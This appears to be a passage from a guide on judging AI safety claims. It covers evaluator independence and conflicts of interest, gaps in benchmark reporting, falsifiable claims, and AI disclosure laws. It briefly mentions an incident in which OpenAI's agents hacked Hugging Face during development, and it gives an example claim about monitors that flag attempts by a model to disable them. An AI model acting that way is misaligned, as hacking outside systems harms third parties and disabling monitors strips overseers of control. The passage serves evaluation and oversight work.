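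After leaders of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September 2026. The letter came from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, and Joy Buolamwini, whose discoveries about face recognition helped to inspire model cards.

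The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. A frontier AI company should not own an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make the evaluator's payment depend on its findings. Each company should bring in several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees for their work. They should also keep their funding and be protected from lawsuits if their findings are unflattering.

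The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps. Evaluators answer a checklist question about whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors. They can truthfully answer no even if a staff member left the developer last month or has a job offer from it.

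During METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR still answered "No" to that question. METR mentioned the talks in the disclosures section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but a reader who relied on the checklist alone would not have known about them.

Older fields have stricter rules on conflicts of interest. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. American heart associations also count ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion, and a panel member with such ties can't vote on the recommendations they affect. Under AEF-1, an evaluator must disclose that a developer's competitor has a stake in it, but may still do the evaluation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, could be an example, since Anthropic invested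 in it in 2025 and OpenAI chose it as an assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman found no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Another complaint is about the evaluators' background. An earlier article, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes shared board members, former employees of AI companies, and money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to this movement.

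These ties could bias findings in opposite directions. An evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient, while one whose donors worry about catastrophe has a reason to emphasise danger. Banning everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who know how AI companies work. It would be more practical to require evaluators to disclose ties from the last few years, and to ask groups with different funders to repeat the most important tests.

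Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is harder to address than their dependence for money. A conflict-of-interest form can't stop a developer from declining to invite an evaluator back. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that companies pay into a common fund for assessments. An evaluator would then not depend on one company for its income, but it would still need that company to grant it access.

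OpenAI's recent programme shows that a contract can give outside evaluators less access than the company promised. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give them employee-level access. On November 16 the company signed agreements with four assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but agreed that the pilot fell short.

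OpenAI had also published principles for outside assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Such a delay is normal in coordinated disclosure if it has an end date. The signatories of the forum's letter would accept only a limited period for removing sensitive material.

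What evaluators can find depends on when they get access to a model. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. As one of OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo Research would benefit from wider access, but its point about timing is sound. When a report mentions outside testing, the reader should check which version the evaluator received and when.

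### What the public record leaves out

Before holding an omission against a developer, it helps to know how common that omission is. Reuel and colleagues provide the best overall picture in their June 2026 audit with the Evaluation Cards tool, which covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The percentages are easy to misquote because each has a different denominator:

| What they counted | Total | Result |
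|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacking at least one basic field for a rerun | 50,461 | 48,698 (96.5%) |
| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 49,865 | 98.2% |
| Groups of results on the same metric, from several organisations, that differed by more than 5% | 181 | 94 (51.9%) |
| Basic fields completed by developers, where developers and outsiders had both reported results | 180 pairs | 0.0% on average |
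| Basic fields completed by outsiders for the same pairs | 180 pairs | 16.6% on average |

For most benchmarks, the basic fields are only the temperature and the token limit. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of the combinations and the token limit from 95.6%. Agent tests also need an evaluation plan and the evaluation's limits, and no agent test record included either. These standards are low, since a tester would need far more than two settings to repeat a test exactly.

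The zero for developers may reflect volunteers leaving out the settings when they copy scores from developers' reports, whereas software copies the settings for some outside results directly from the test's logs. Readers should check the original report before concluding that a developer withheld something.

The collection also over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and it omits any result that nobody has added. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of its agent benchmark results and 12.5% of its general ones, but only 0.8% of its safety ones. These figures are compatible with the finding that 68% of the evaluations in system cards were internal, because the collection includes results from any source, while the system-card study counted what developers cited in their own reports.

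About 900 model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and only 7.2% of them, or about 65, showed a gap between those results above the threshold. The much higher disagreement rate of 51.9% covers only the 181 groups in which several organisations had scored the same metric, so it does not mean that half of all published results conflict.

The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is 80% and two testers each ask it 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time, even with identical protocols. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, a gap that large would almost certainly have a cause other than sampling error.

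Mismatched names can also create false disagreements. In a sample that Reuel and colleagues checked, their software had matched model names correctly 98.3% of the time, but benchmark names only 77.4% of the time. In one of their examples, one organisation reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same one.

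Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, show a more convincing gap. They ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, a difference far too large for chance. Of the 213 GPT-5 results in the collection, 202 lacked a basic field, so a reader who wanted to explain the difference would often have to ask the testers.

The audit's figure for general documentation is its least informative. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the fields the tool looks for. But the tool leaves most of those fields empty when it has no separate description of a benchmark, and it had one for only 211 of the 635. Many of the other 424 may have thorough papers that the tool had not yet processed.

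The EvalEval Coalition, the research community behind the tool, treats an absent field as "a claim not made" and never fills it with an estimate. The same rule is useful for readers. For example, if a developer doesn't give the number of attempts, the score may be the best of ten rather than the result of a single attempt.

How much an omission matters depends on the claim. Omitting the token limit seriously weakens a claim about the most a model can do, but omitting energy use does not affect it.

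Developers may also treat a complete form as a sign of quality. Reuel and colleagues warn of this and deliberately give no grades or pass marks. A developer could fill in every field for an easy test that has little to do with the danger in question, which is why the check of the claim comes before the check of the protocol.

### What would have changed the conclusion

The last check is to look for a possible result that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. If there is none, the test did not support the conclusion. Reed and colleagues found no report that met this criterion, although two companies met part of it. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. Anthropic published a threshold for some individual tests but didn't explain how it would combine their results. A reader could see that the model had passed one threshold and stayed below another, but not which pattern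 of results would have changed the overall verdict.

Reed and colleagues don't think developers need a rigid rule. A developer could publish an example of the evidence that would worry it, such as expert-level scores on three named tests and a successful trial by novices, and still revise its view if it learned something new. Readers could then tell when the developer had changed its standard after seeing the results.

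Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies the same idea to outside assessment. Evaluators would start from a developer's stated safety claims, try to verify or refute each one, and publish what they found. For this to work, the claims must be specific enough to fail a test, such as "Our monitors cover every internal use of the model and flag at least 95% of attempts to disable them" rather than "Our monitoring is strong." Cotra has pointed out that companies don't usually make such claims, so evaluators may first have to persuade them to.

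For Heron 2, Larkfield could say in one sentence that it would have withdrawn the claim of improvement if the 95% interval for the paired difference between the two models had included zero. That sentence would also have exposed the missing score for Heron 1.

### What the law requires developers to publish

Laws on advanced AI now require some of this information, but they divide it between the public and regulators. The main provisions are:

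| Law or code | What the public gets | What regulators get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework from large developers; a report with each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use | In force |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation, including test results, on request; reports of serious incidents for the most capable models | In force for general-purpose models |
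| EU code of practice | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The full framework and model reports | Voluntary; companies choose whether to sign |
| New York's RAISE Act | Documents similar to California's | Reports of safety incidents | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

California's SB 53 is the law most directly relevant to model reports. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, because they have much of the technical expertise. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims. The law is also meant to produce better evidence for future laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

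The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Any developer that releases one must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

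A summary under SB 53 can be very short. The law doesn't require prompts, token limits, margins of error or item-level results, so a report could comply and still fail most of STREAM's criteria. It also doesn't require tests of fairness or everyday reliability. Its rules on redactions are stricter than current practice. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

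Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. The state may therefore know of incidents that a customer won't find in a company's public documents.

The EU collects more detail about testing than California does but makes less of it public. A developer must keep technical documentation that covers how it tested the model and what it found, and hand it over if the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks. The training summary is the only document that the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish, and it does not cover test scores. The only exception is for developers of older models, who have until August 2027 to comply.

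Companies that sign the code of practice agree to send the AI Office a full report on each of their most capable models. They must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the company is the first to judge whether it is. An AI Office official may therefore be able to make all seven checks on a model when a customer can make only two or three.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Leaving out token limits does not violate the law.
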